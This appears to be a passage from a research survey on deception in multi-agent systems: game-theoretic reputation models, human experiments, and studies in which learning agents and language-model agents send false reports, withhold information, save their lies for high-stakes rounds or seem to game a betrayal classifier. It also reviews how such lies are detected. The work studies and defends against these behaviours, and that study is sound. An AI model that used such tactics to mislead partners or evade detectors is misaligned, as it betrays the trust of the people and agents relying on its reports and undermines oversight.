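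Noukhovitch and colleagues reserve the word communication for exchanges that benefit both sides, and call an exchange manipulation if either side exploits the other. In the runs with numerical messages, the receiver usually exploited the sender, which is the reverse of deception. That particular design was at fault, since another set-up with numerical messages produced communication that helped both agents.

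Researchers can easily miss exploitation if they only add up the agents' losses. With targets 120° apart, an even split gives each agent a loss of 60°, and full exploitation gives one agent 0° and the other 120°, so the total is 120° in both cases. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest adding the squares of the losses instead, which gives 7,200 for the even split and 14,400 for exploitation. Measures of how strongly a message influences the receiver have the same weakness as the simple total, because a successful lie influences the receiver too.

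An agent that would lose by revealing what it knows can also learn to say nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues reran an older negotiation game in which two agents divide a pool of items by making proposals in turn. When neither could see the other's proposals, the agent that moved first took nearly everything. The researchers then let each agent choose which parts of its proposal to show. The second agent tried to communicate, but the first hid its whole proposal and kept its advantage. When the researchers changed the rules so that a deal required matching proposals, both agents did badly without communication, and both learned to communicate when they could.

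Silence also prevailed in a recent study of the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to explain honest signals between relatives. One animal may be thirsty, and another has water that it can give away at some risk to its own survival. Each values the other's survival in proportion to how closely they are related. Maynard Smith expected the first animal to signal only when thirsty, and the second to give water only when it sees a signal.

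In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of learning agents play this game for 500 rounds, with signals that lowered the sender's payoff. They repeated each set-up 1,000 times. In one set-up, giving was too risky to be worthwhile. In 97% of those runs the donor learned to always keep the water, and in 83% the other agent learned never to signal. When relatedness was higher and giving was safer, the donor learned in 95% of runs to give every time, whether or not it saw a signal. The other agent learned to stay silent in 46% of runs, which was still its most common strategy.

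Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's simulations show that learners tend to drop a costly signal that carries no information. They don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling. In each simulation the first agent was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so its signal gave the donor no new information. The paper's argument that signalling never benefits the signaller also holds the donor's action fixed, which leaves out a donor that gives only when asked.

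### One selfish agent among teammates that cannot adapt

A sender can exploit a receiver much more when the receiver is fixed. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a team of agents to cooperate on a grid, where nearby agents could exchange messages. The messages were lists of numbers computed from what each agent observed. The researchers then froze the team's policies, replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and trained that agent alone.

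The agent's training traced how its messages changed the other agents' actions and reinforced the changes that raised its own reward, though it was not rewarded specifically for lying. This leads to manipulation more directly than the trial and error in the running example.

The agents faced three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored an area with obstacles, and each earned a reward for entering a cell that no agent had visited. The second task, split coverage, rewarded them only for cells in the right-hand half. In path planning, sixteen agents each had to reach a goal and stay there, and no two could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average reward per agent.

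| Task | Selfish agent, unable to send messages | Selfish agent, sending messages | Selfish agent, after the team retrains | Team member, before the selfish agent joins | Team member, while it sends messages | Team member, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Split coverage | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path planning | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 29.1 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

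The ability to send messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. The path-planning figure is the least certain, because the silent agent's reward varied widely between trials.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its message. The reconstructions were accurate for the cooperative agents, but for the selfish agent they gave a false picture of which cells it had covered. This false picture then distorted the other agents' own maps. This is deception by the behavioural definition, since the false messages benefited the selfish agent because the team acted on them.

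The lies did much more damage in path planning than in split coverage. In split coverage, they raised the selfish agent's reward by about 63 and lowered its five teammates' combined reward by about 64, so they mostly moved reward from the team to the liar. In path planning, the selfish agent gained about 20 while its fifteen teammates lost nearly 290 in total. This is probably because an agent sent the wrong way in path planning also blocks others, whereas in split coverage another agent can still claim an unvisited cell.

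When Blumenkamp and Prorok gave the selfish agent its own area, with nothing to compete for, its messages no longer affected performance. This supports the view that false messages helped the agent because it was competing for a limited reward, not only because it was selfish.

Blumenkamp and Prorok also let the team resume training with the selfish agent present. The team recovered most or nearly all of its loss, and in every task the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned when it couldn't send messages. The lies worked only while the team kept interpreting messages as it had originally learned to. But the experiment doesn't show that a team can always overcome deception by adapting, because Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning at the same time to future work.

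### Language models and words with fixed meanings

Language models start with a shared language, so they can send a plainly false message from the first round, unlike the learners that invent their own symbols. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's position in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model saw the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and sent one message.

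The models added their bias to the truth. If the state was 0.40 and the bias 0.12, the typical message was 0.52. Such a message is false but highly informative. At that bias, the messages scored 0.815 for normalised mutual information, whereas the most informative equilibrium would score 0.183. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

How well this exaggeration works depends on the receiver. A receiver that knows the sender adds 0.12 subtracts it and recovers the truth, so the sender gains nothing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with this kind of receiver. A receiver that took the number at face value would choose 0.52, the sender's preferred action.

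The reasoning models could be strategically vague when prompted. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other models almost never did. This suggests that the reasoning models can play the game better than they do by default, so they may be less open if the instructions change.

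A small private interest can be enough to make an agent send false reports when the receiver can't check them. In one experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents play drones exploring a grid. In each round a coordinator names several target cells, each worth between −1 and 2 points. Agent 1 knows the values and reports them to Agent 2, which knows only what Agent 1 tells it. Agent 2 chooses a cell first, and Agent 1 then chooses from the rest. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

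Under these instructions, Agent 1 can gain by lying. Suppose the best two cells are worth 2 and 1. The team gets 3 whichever agent takes which, but an honest report would send Agent 2 to the cell worth 2. If Agent 1 swaps the two values in its report, it gains a point without reducing the team's total. In one run, Agent 1 described a cell worth 1 as worth 2 and a cell worth 2 as worth 0. Agent 2 then took the cell worth 1, and Agent 1 took the cell worth 2.

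Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values that Agent 1 reported were false. Every run contained false values, most commonly a 2 reported as a 1 or a 1 reported as a 2. Huang and colleagues interpret this as calculated deception that stays close enough to the truth to remain credible.

That fits many of the reports, but not all. In the last round of the same run, Agent 1 reported a hazard worth −1 as a cell worth 1, which could have lost the team points if Agent 2 had gone there. Agent 1 had both a team goal and a private goal in all eight runs. Without runs in which it had only the team goal, we can't tell how many of the 72 false values came from the private goal and how many were mistakes.

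A private goal can also make an agent share less without making it lie more. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) used the party game Werewolf, in which six villagers try to identify two hidden werewolves through discussion and votes. One villager, the Seer, can secretly learn other players' roles, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player each night. The researchers told one player to care only about its own survival.

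The Seer revealed its role or findings in 53% of its statements when it wanted its team to win, and in 37% when it was selfish. For the Doctor, the share fell from 44% to 34%. Selfish Doctors also protected themselves much more often, 38% of the time instead of 6% in one model. A selfish player on the villagers' side lowered the team's win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only a few settings. Saying a lot makes a player a target in this game, but saying little looks suspicious, and keeping quiet didn't significantly improve the selfish player's own chance of survival.

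### Agents that rewrite their own strategy

Language-model agents can also learn without any change to their parameters, by reviewing what happened and rewriting their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents competing for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders try to persuade a client, which sees only what they say. A separate auditor compares the bidders' statements with their true abilities and costs.

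Some scenarios give both bidders a reason to lie. In one, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs only 10 days but can't charge less than $6,500. Neither bidder can win honestly if its rival claims to meet both conditions.

Before the agents revised their strategies, and with no instruction to lie or be honest, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Each agent then went through a five-round session, reflected on why it had won or lost, and rewrote its strategy once. The share of turns containing a false claim rose for all six models, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 48% for Grok 4. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

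The rise in win rates is hard to interpret. The client must pick one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but before the revision each bidder won less than an eighth of the time in every match. The starting figures also match those from single-message bids, although the agents revised their strategies after five-round sessions. In a single-message bid, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of deceptive sessions, but Ying and colleagues report that 64% of turns and 94% of sessions were deceptive for GPT-5. The evidence that these models make false claims when bidding is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one revision made them more deceptive or more successful.

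The auditor, another language model, agreed well with human judges about which turns were deceptive. The agents also recognised their own false claims when asked afterwards, unless Ying and colleagues had encouraged them to deceive. This makes it unlikely that most of the false claims came from confusion about the facts.

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revisions, using ten of the scenarios. Agents they encouraged to deceive also succeeded in scenarios they hadn't seen, and two models won every time. Agents they told to win honestly did less well in new scenarios, and one won 67% of the time. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily than honesty because an honest bid has to rely on the bidder's particular strengths.

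That explanation is plausible, but the agents told to be honest were not a truthful comparison group, since about 40% of their turns still contained false claims. With that instruction, two of the models averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that revised their strategies without guidance. The instruction did more to change how the agents distributed their false claims than to stop them. The client also had no way to check a claim and no later dealings with the winner, so a bidder risked nothing by lying.

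### Which agents met the same partner again

Many of these agents dealt with the same partner repeatedly, but few could base their behaviour on what the partner had done before.

| Study | Contact | Response to earlier conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Condorelli and Furlan | Same pair for up to 10 million rounds | None within play; estimates change through learning |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, circle game | Same pair throughout training, with one message per game | None within a game |
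| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi | Same pair for 500 rounds | Each agent sees both actions from the round before |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | Same team throughout training | The team adapts only when the researchers retrain it |
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | One message | None |
| Huang and colleagues, relay experiment | Same pair for four rounds | The receiver has no independent way to check reports |
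| Fauchard and colleagues | Same group for one game | Players can vote out someone they suspect |
| Ying and colleagues | Same rival and client for one session | A rival can challenge claims, but the client can't verify them |

Condorelli and Furlan left out memory because they wanted their pair of agents to represent a large population of strangers. They also gave future rewards no weight. A sender designed this way can't learn to stay honest in order to be believed later, however many times it meets the same receiver.

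Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's agents could have learned to respond to each other's last move, but they had no information to report in their signals. They found the predicted strategies more often when they gave little weight to the future. With a longer memory, they more often fell into repeating cycles of actions.

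## Telling the truth until a lie pays most

A sender that plans ahead can tell the truth at first and save its lie for the round in which being believed is worth most. This can work if the receiver tracks the sender's record but is unsure of its motives, because each true message can then make the next one more believable. German counter-intelligence tried this on Moscow in the Second World War, according to *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016). It captured radio transmitters from a Soviet spy network and continued to send Moscow accurate and important information, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a false message could do real damage. The plan didn't quite succeed, because the network's captured leader got a warning out.

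### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how such a record gains value and when a sender benefits from exploiting it. The sender is either a friend, whose preferences match the receiver's, or an enemy, whose preferences oppose them, and the receiver doesn't know which. The main result, as summarised in *Honestly Dishonest*, is that even an enemy can be truthful because it wants to look like a friend. Morris (1997) describes the enemy as investing in its reputation by telling the truth and exploiting it by lying.

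A friend in this model always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy. How much a true message reveals depends on how tempting a lie was. Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is a friend with probability f, and that an enemy would lie in this round with probability x. A true message then raises the probability of a friend to

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − x)].

If f is 0.4 and an enemy would lie half the time, a true message raises f to 0.57. If the stakes are so low that an enemy would never lie, f stays at 0.4 no matter how many true messages arrive.

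A two-round example with the payoffs from Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment shows what an enemy gives up and gets back. In each round, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender sees the state and reports 0 or 1, and the receiver then picks any number between 0 and 1. An enemy sender earns the square of the distance between that number and the state, and the receiver earns 1 minus that square. The receiver's best choice differs from the report by the probability it assigns to the report being false, called its doubt here. If its doubt about a report of 1 is 0.2, it picks 0.8.

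Suppose the second round counts three times as much as the first, and the receiver starts out believing there is a 40% chance that the sender is a friend. In equilibrium, an enemy lies in the first round about 56% of the time, which makes lying at once and waiting to lie in the second round equally good. If the receiver expected enemies always to tell the truth in the first round, it would believe the first report completely and learn nothing from it about the sender, so an enemy could gain 1 by lying at once and do no worse in the second round. If the receiver expected enemies always to lie in the first round, it would take a true report as proof that the sender was a friend, so an enemy could gain 3 by telling the truth first and then lying.

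| Enemy's plan | Doubt in round 1 | Enemy earns | Doubt in round 2 | Enemy earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.19 |

An enemy that tells the truth in the first round earns 0.33 less in that round and 0.33 more in the second. A true first report raises the receiver's confidence that it faces a friend from 40% to 60%, only because more than half of the enemies would have exposed themselves by lying. If the second round counted twenty times as much as the first, an enemy would lie in the first round only about 40% of the time. A true first report would then be weaker evidence of a friend, and would raise the receiver's confidence only to about 53%.

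An enemy can deceive a receiver for longer if friends also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to senders with imperfect information and concluded that a deceiver can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose a friend's reports are wrong 10% of the time and an enemy's 50% of the time. A receiver that is 60% confident it faces a friend drops to 23% after one wrong report. Three correct reports then bring it back to 64%.

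Morris shows that concern for reputation can make a friend lie too. Suppose a bad investment adviser wants to unload certain stocks and therefore always recommends buying. A good adviser that honestly recommends buying looks a little more like a bad one, which makes its future advice less useful to the client. The good adviser may therefore keep quiet about a profitable trade. In Morris's model, it can be honest if the decision at hand is important enough, but if the decision is unimportant enough, its advice can't convey any information. This problem arises because the bad adviser is biased in a known direction. If the bad adviser simply wanted the client to be wrong, a good adviser would best protect its reputation by telling the truth.

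### People facing liars and truthful machines

Ettinger and Jehiel tested a twenty-round version of this game on volunteers in Paris, most of them undergraduates. Each receiver faced one sender for all twenty rounds and learned after every round whether the report had been true. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the state. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. Human senders had to lie in 9, 10 or 11 rounds but could choose which. Receivers knew how common the machines were and that human senders lied in about half the rounds, but not what determined those senders' pay.

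In equilibrium, about 15% of human senders should have told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, but 27.5% did. The equilibrium share can never be higher than the ratio of machines to people, here 25%. If it were, a sender with four true reports behind it would be more likely to lie in the fifth round than not, receivers would bet against its report, and an enemy would do better to tell the truth. In the experiment there were about 22 such deceivers for every 20 machines, yet they still scored more than people who lied earlier. In equilibrium, every plan that people use should earn the same number of points on average, but over the first five rounds the deceivers averaged 362 points (a hundred times the payoffs above), compared with 297 for the people who lied earlier.

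The deceivers did well because most receivers didn't become suspicious in the fifth round. Ettinger and Jehiel explain this with what they call a coarse receiver, which knows that people lie half the time on average and assumes that they are equally likely to lie in every round. Such a receiver takes four true reports in a row as strong evidence that the sender is a machine.

| Round | Chance that an enemy with a clean record lies, in equilibrium | Receiver's doubt, in equilibrium | Coarse receiver's doubt |
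|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 5 (counts five times) | 100% | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Among actual receivers who had not yet seen a lie, average doubt fell slowly from 0.32 in the first round to just over 0.28 in the fifth. It should have been about 0.5 in the fifth round, because about half of the senders with four true reports then lied. Of the receivers who had heard four true reports, 59% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth round, and 24% grew more trusting and then turned wary in the fifth. The wary group averaged 701 points over the five rounds and the trusting group 627. The trusting receivers would have done better on average by ignoring every report and always picking 0.5, which guaranteed 675 points.

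Ettinger and Jehiel fit the results by assuming that a quarter of the players reason strategically and the rest coarsely. They chose that proportion to match the 27.5%, so the match proves little. Variants of the experiment are a better test. When only one sender in ten was a machine, equilibrium theory predicted that the share of deceivers would fall to about 7.5%, but it was still 25%. When the fifth round counted ten times as much, the theory predicted a small rise, to 18%. The share instead fell to 19%, close to the predicted level but in the wrong direction. When senders could lie as often as they liked, 28% used the tactic, so the fixed number of lies hadn't produced it.

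Neither account fits the variant in which the game ended right after the fifth round. Only 5% of human senders in that variant told the truth four times and then lied, even though the later rounds don't affect the equilibrium of the first five. Ettinger and Jehiel say they have no good explanation for the difference.

### Exploiting an opponent that counts

A program can make the coarse receiver's mistake if it predicts another agent's actions from how often that agent has taken each one before. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) work out how much an agent can gain from such an opponent. Their games have no messages, so the agent misleads its opponent through its own past play, as a pool hustler does by losing a few games on purpose before playing for money.

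A count-based learner chooses its action using only the number of times the other player has taken each action, not their order. Ahmadi and colleagues focus on a learner that picks the action that would have earned it the most against all of those past actions. This policy is best if the other player draws its actions at random from a fixed distribution. They call play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mix of actions that the opponent knows in advance, so randomising, as in a poker bluff, doesn't count as deception. The deception bonus is the payoff from the best sequence of actions minus the payoff from the best announced mix.

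One of their games amounts to a guessing game. The deceiver plays Left or Right, and the learner either guesses which or passes. Each cell gives the deceiver's payoff, then the learner's, and ε is a very small positive number.

| | Learner guesses Left | Learner guesses Right | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver plays Left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, ε |
| Deceiver plays Right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, ε |

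The deceiver's best announced mix is to play each side half the time. The learner then passes, and the deceiver earns 0. But suppose the deceiver instead alternates, starting with Right. The learner breaks ties toward Left, so it guesses Left in the first round.

| Round | Earlier plays of Left and Right | Learner | Deceiver | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | guesses Left | Right | 1 |
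| 2 | 0 and 1 | guesses Right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | passes | Right | 0 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | guesses Right | Left | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | passes | Right | 0 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | guesses Right | Left | 1 |

The deceiver earns 4 points in six rounds, which equals its deception bonus, and about half a point a round for as long as the game lasts. The alternation is obvious, but the learner can't detect it because it discards the order of the plays.

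Finding the best sequence can be much harder than this. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In one of their games, the deceiver has only five actions but needs 12,901 rounds to set up its single payoff. But this difficulty gives a learner in a small game little protection, because they also give methods that find the best sequence exactly when the deceiver has few actions or the learner has a short memory.

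They also measured the bonus in random games, using 500 games for each setting and drawing payoffs uniformly between −1 and 1. The bonus was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions. When the two players' payoffs were independent, it was consistently low, probably because such games usually contain an outcome that suits both players. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It also depends on the learner, and Ahmadi and colleagues cite work that identifies learning rules against which no bonus is possible.

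The same analysis applies to messages if the receiver counts how many are true and how many are false. In the running example, acting on reports is worthwhile if at least a third of them are true. If B judges A only by this count, B keeps listening as long as at least a third of A's reports have been true, so A can lie about two-thirds of the time. When every round matters equally, A gains almost nothing by choosing when to lie, since B would also act on the reports of a sender that openly announced this rate. When some rounds matter more than others, A can gain by telling the truth in the third of rounds that matter least and lying in the rest, which leaves B's count unchanged.

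### When the stakes rise or the end is near

An agent with no hidden hostility can also deceive its partner when the stakes rise sharply. Suppose both agents in the running example follow the grim trigger, and one round counts w times as much as the others. A gains 2w by lying in that round and loses 2δ/(1 − δ) from the babbling that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 18, so A will lie if w is more than 9. A may have been honest in a hundred ordinary rounds because honesty gave it a higher payoff, so B can't use those rounds to predict what A will do in this one.

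B can protect itself by ignoring reports in that round alone, but then both agents lose the benefit of communicating when it is greatest. Dividing the decision is often better. If w is 16, B could split the decision into two parts that each count 8 times as much as an ordinary round, and check the first report before acting on the second. A would gain 16 by lying in either part, but it would lose 18 if it lied in the second and about 31 if it lied in the first, so it stays honest in both.

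*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where it is the receiver whose motives are hidden. The sender reports what it knows to a receiver that may be biased and use the information for its own ends. If the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement starts with small decisions and moves to larger ones, because a biased receiver then has more to lose later than it can gain now. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first decisions and the faster they grow. Both sides also prefer to spread the decisions over as many rounds as possible. However, a biased receiver that has behaved well throughout has no reason to hold back at the last and largest decision.

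A known last round creates the same temptation even when the stakes stay the same. The grim trigger can't deter a lie in that round, and if both agents know each other's motives, it then fails in every earlier round too. Some doubt about motives can keep it working in earlier rounds.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through an example about actions rather than messages. A board fills a post five times, choosing each time between a safe candidate, worth 0.5 to it, and an able one, worth 1 if he behaves well and 0 if he doesn't. The board initially thinks the able candidate has a 1/3 chance of being dependable. If he isn't, he prefers to misbehave but also wants the job. In the equilibrium they describe, an undependable candidate behaves well for three terms, behaves well with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and misbehaves in the fifth. The board's belief stays at 1/3 through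 the first three terms, since either type would behave well, and rises to 1/2 only after a good fourth term. The board is then indifferent between the two candidates.

By their formula, a much smaller chance that the able candidate is dependable would be enough to keep him behaving well at first in a longer relationship. If the board put that chance at 1%, he would behave well until seven terms remained, whether the relationship lasted twenty terms or two hundred. A receiver can prevent the sender from counting down to the end by keeping it from knowing which round is last.

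Receivers that can't change the stakes or hide when the game ends can still doubt more when the sender would gain more from a lie. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, a receiver that raises its doubt from 0.1 to 0.5 in the fifth round loses 1.2 more if the report is true and 2.8 less if it is false, so the change is worthwhile if the chance of a lie is above 30%. People can learn to do this when they know what the sender wants. In sessions where receivers knew that human senders gained from receivers' mistakes, senders that told the truth four times and then lied averaged 386 points in the first two games and 285 in the last three. Receivers who didn't know the senders' motives showed no such improvement over five games.

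## Detecting a liar and ceasing to listen

A receiver that doubts every important report protects itself from lies but loses the benefit of true reports. It does better if it can work out which senders lie. The clearest evidence comes when the receiver learns the fact, as in the running example, where B earns 0 after acting on a false report. A receiver can detect a false promise when it sees that the sender hasn't done what it promised. If the receiver can see neither the fact nor the action, it can only check whether the message or the sender's behaviour looks unusual.

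Promises are fairly easy to check, since the receiver only has to wait. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared what language-model agents announced with what they did next in a repeated game of cooperation and defection. It again used mutual information, here between a message and the sender's next action, so messages that fully predicted a choice between two equally likely actions would score one bit. Agents with a benevolent or neutral persona scored about half a bit. Agents with a deceptive persona scored 0.02 bits, because they mostly promised to cooperate whatever they did next. They made such promises in 89% of their messages before defecting and 75% before cooperating. If such an agent defects half the time, its promise to cooperate should raise the receiver's estimate that it will defect, but only from 50% to 54%.

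A low score means that a sender's messages are useless, not necessarily that the sender is lying. An agent that sent random words would also score zero, while one that always did the opposite of what it announced would score high.

Unusual behaviour is the weakest evidence of lying, because a careful liar can avoid it. In Huang and colleagues' drone experiment, the most common false reports swapped 1s and 2s, which are both ordinary values in that game, so a receiver looking for strange reports would have noticed nothing unusual.

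### How much one false report should count

How far a false report should lower the receiver's opinion of the sender depends on how often honest senders make mistakes. Suppose B is initially 90% confident that A is honest. An honest sender gets its fact wrong with probability e, and a liar sends a false report 80% of the time. After one false report, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is honest as

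0.9e / (0.9e + 0.1 × 0.8).

If e is 5%, this is 0.045/0.125, or 36%. This kind of liar tells the truth only 20% of the time, and B needs reports to be true at least a third of the time. B should therefore stop listening once its confidence that A is honest falls below roughly 20%.

| Error rate of an honest sender | B's confidence after one false report | After two | After three | False reports in a row before B should stop listening |
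|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 5% | 36% | 3% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 20% | 69% | 36% | 12% | 3 |

True reports raise B's confidence in A. With an error rate of 5%, one true report after the first false one raises it from 36% to 73%. The calculation assumes that a liar lies at a fixed rate, so B will place too much trust in a liar that saves its lies for the important rounds.

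B can be sure that A is a liar and still do better by listening. If liars lied only 40% of the time, acting on their reports would earn B 1.8 on average, compared with 1 for ignoring them. B would then ignore A only to retaliate, and would earn less by doing so.

A receiver can also estimate a sender's honesty without dividing senders into two types. After t true reports and f false ones, a standard estimate of the chance that the next report is true is (t + 1)/(t + f + 2). This is 50% before any reports and 75% after eight true reports and two false ones.

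Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, applied this method to language-model agents, with older evidence gradually losing weight. Five parties negotiated over 20 projects in turn, and one secretly aimed to make every negotiation fail while giving plausible reasons for its objections. After each negotiation, the agents counted the evidence for and against each of the others, and a formula turned the counts into trust scores. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 90% to 95% of assessments, mostly because their trust in each other rose from the starting value of 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed near 0.5, since the agents recorded far less evidence against it than in favour of the others.

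An alternative method scored the parties on five fixed signs of obstruction, such as casting the vote that sank a proposal. It led one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to distrust honest parties that were merely bargaining hard. At least 70% of the votes the model cast on proposals from parties it distrusted were on proposals from honest parties.

Models can also identify a reliable source from its record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On a harder set, two small models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

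### Comparing messages with actions

An earlier defence checked a sender's reports about the world against its actions. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) tried it in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, using the coverage task in which Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent had learned to mislead its teammates.

Each agent broadcasts what it observes. The cooperative agents all follow the same policy, so a receiver can work out what it would do itself if the report were true and compare that with what the sender does. For example, a sender that reports unexplored cells on its left and turns right has acted inconsistently. To allow for small differences, the receiver estimates how much future reward the sender's action gives up compared with the expected one, and counts the action as consistent if the loss is below a threshold. The receiver's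 trust in the sender is the probability that it will use the sender's messages. Trust starts at 1, rises after consistent actions and falls after inconsistent ones. The more inconsistent actions on record, the more each new one lowers trust.

With this defence, three cooperative agents and one selfish agent covered about as much of the map as they did with an idealised filter that rejects messages unlike those the team normally sends. After the team retrained alongside the selfish agent, the filter stopped working because the team's own messages had changed, but the consistency check worked as well as before. Ignoring the selfish agent did the team little harm, since its correct messages helped no more than silence did.

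The method distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the selfish one. It also tests whether a sender acts like a teammate, which is only indirect evidence that its messages are true. It would therefore reject an honest agent with different goals and accept a liar whose actions matched its lies. Agents from different developers would be harder to check, because the receiver would not have the sender's policy for comparison.

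### A game designed for betrayal

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) describes a game in which victims quickly learn that a message was wrong but can't be sure why. Each agent looks for food in its own grid, which it can't see, but it can see the other agents' grids and sends each of them a message about where their food is. On its turn, an agent chooses one cell and earns a reward if it finds food there. If it finds none, it grows hungrier, and hunger adds noise to the messages it sends. Any food left over moves to a random grid for the next round, and the game ends when all the food is gone.

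An agent can gain by misdirecting its partner, because food the partner misses may appear in the agent's own grid. But a partner that goes hungry for too long gives unreliable directions, so a liar has to let it eat sometimes. Hunger also makes lies harder to detect, since the victim can't distinguish a lie from a message distorted by noise.

Pittaras trained one agent, Alice, for 100,000 steps with a partner, Bob, that always told the truth. Each grid had five cells. A message counted as a betrayal if, before any noise, it pointed to a cell without food. Betrayals became more common during training, and Alice came to earn more per step than Bob.

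Alice, the liar, did better than Bob, its victim. But Pittaras did not train an honest version of Alice for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that Alice did better by lying than it would have by telling the truth. Bob also kept telling the truth whatever Alice did, so only the effects of hunger discouraged Alice from lying.

Pittaras then recorded 500 games and trained a small neural network to recognise betrayals from 33 features of each turn, including hunger, rewards and messages. Its macro F1 score was 68%, compared with 49% for a baseline that guessed according to probabilities. This score averages performance on betrayals and on honest turns, and falls when the classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The network beat the baseline, but it made far too many mistakes to justify ending cooperation after it flagged a single betrayal.

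Pittaras planned to use the classifier's estimate of betrayal to penalise agents during training, either by reducing their reward or by changing the loss, but these penalties remained proposals. In early attempts, agents seemed to game the classifier, bringing its betrayal scores close to zero. Pittaras took this as a sign that the 33 features didn't capture deception precisely. Training against an imperfect detector can reward both honesty and lies that the detector misses.

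### Honest senders that nobody believes

Receivers often judge a message by whether it fits what they already believe, so they can disbelieve honest senders when their own beliefs are wrong. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, modelled agents that meet in pairs and talk about how honest they and the others are. Each agent tells the truth at a fixed rate and keeps a rough tally of how honest each of the others has seemed.

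The agents can't look up whether a statement was true, so they rely on signs. A liar has a 10% chance of blushing, which exposes the lie. An agent that describes itself as less honest than the listener thought is probably telling the truth. The listener treats a statement that differs greatly from its own opinion as a likely lie.

Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 simulations with three agents. The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time but had an average reputation of only about 0.65, while an agent that told the truth 80% of the time averaged about 0.7. The most honest agent's reputation clustered around 0.925 and 0.325, so the others often took it for a habitual liar. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, explains that this happened because the agent's opinions differed too much from the group's.

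Liars avoided this problem by stating a slightly altered version of what the listener already believed. The third agent lied most of the time and had an average reputation of about 0.2. When Enßlin and colleagues made it lie every time, its average reputation doubled to 0.4, probably because it no longer made damaging admissions.

In one run, the agents ignored what the others said and judged them mainly by their blushes, which gave them the right general tendencies but made them learn slowly. When they listened, they formed much more accurate opinions from the same sequence of conversations, although they became too sure of a wrong estimate for one agent. These results depend on rules that Enßlin and colleagues chose partly for illustration. Honest agents would probably fare better if listeners could later check even some of the statements.

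### Refusing good advice along with bad

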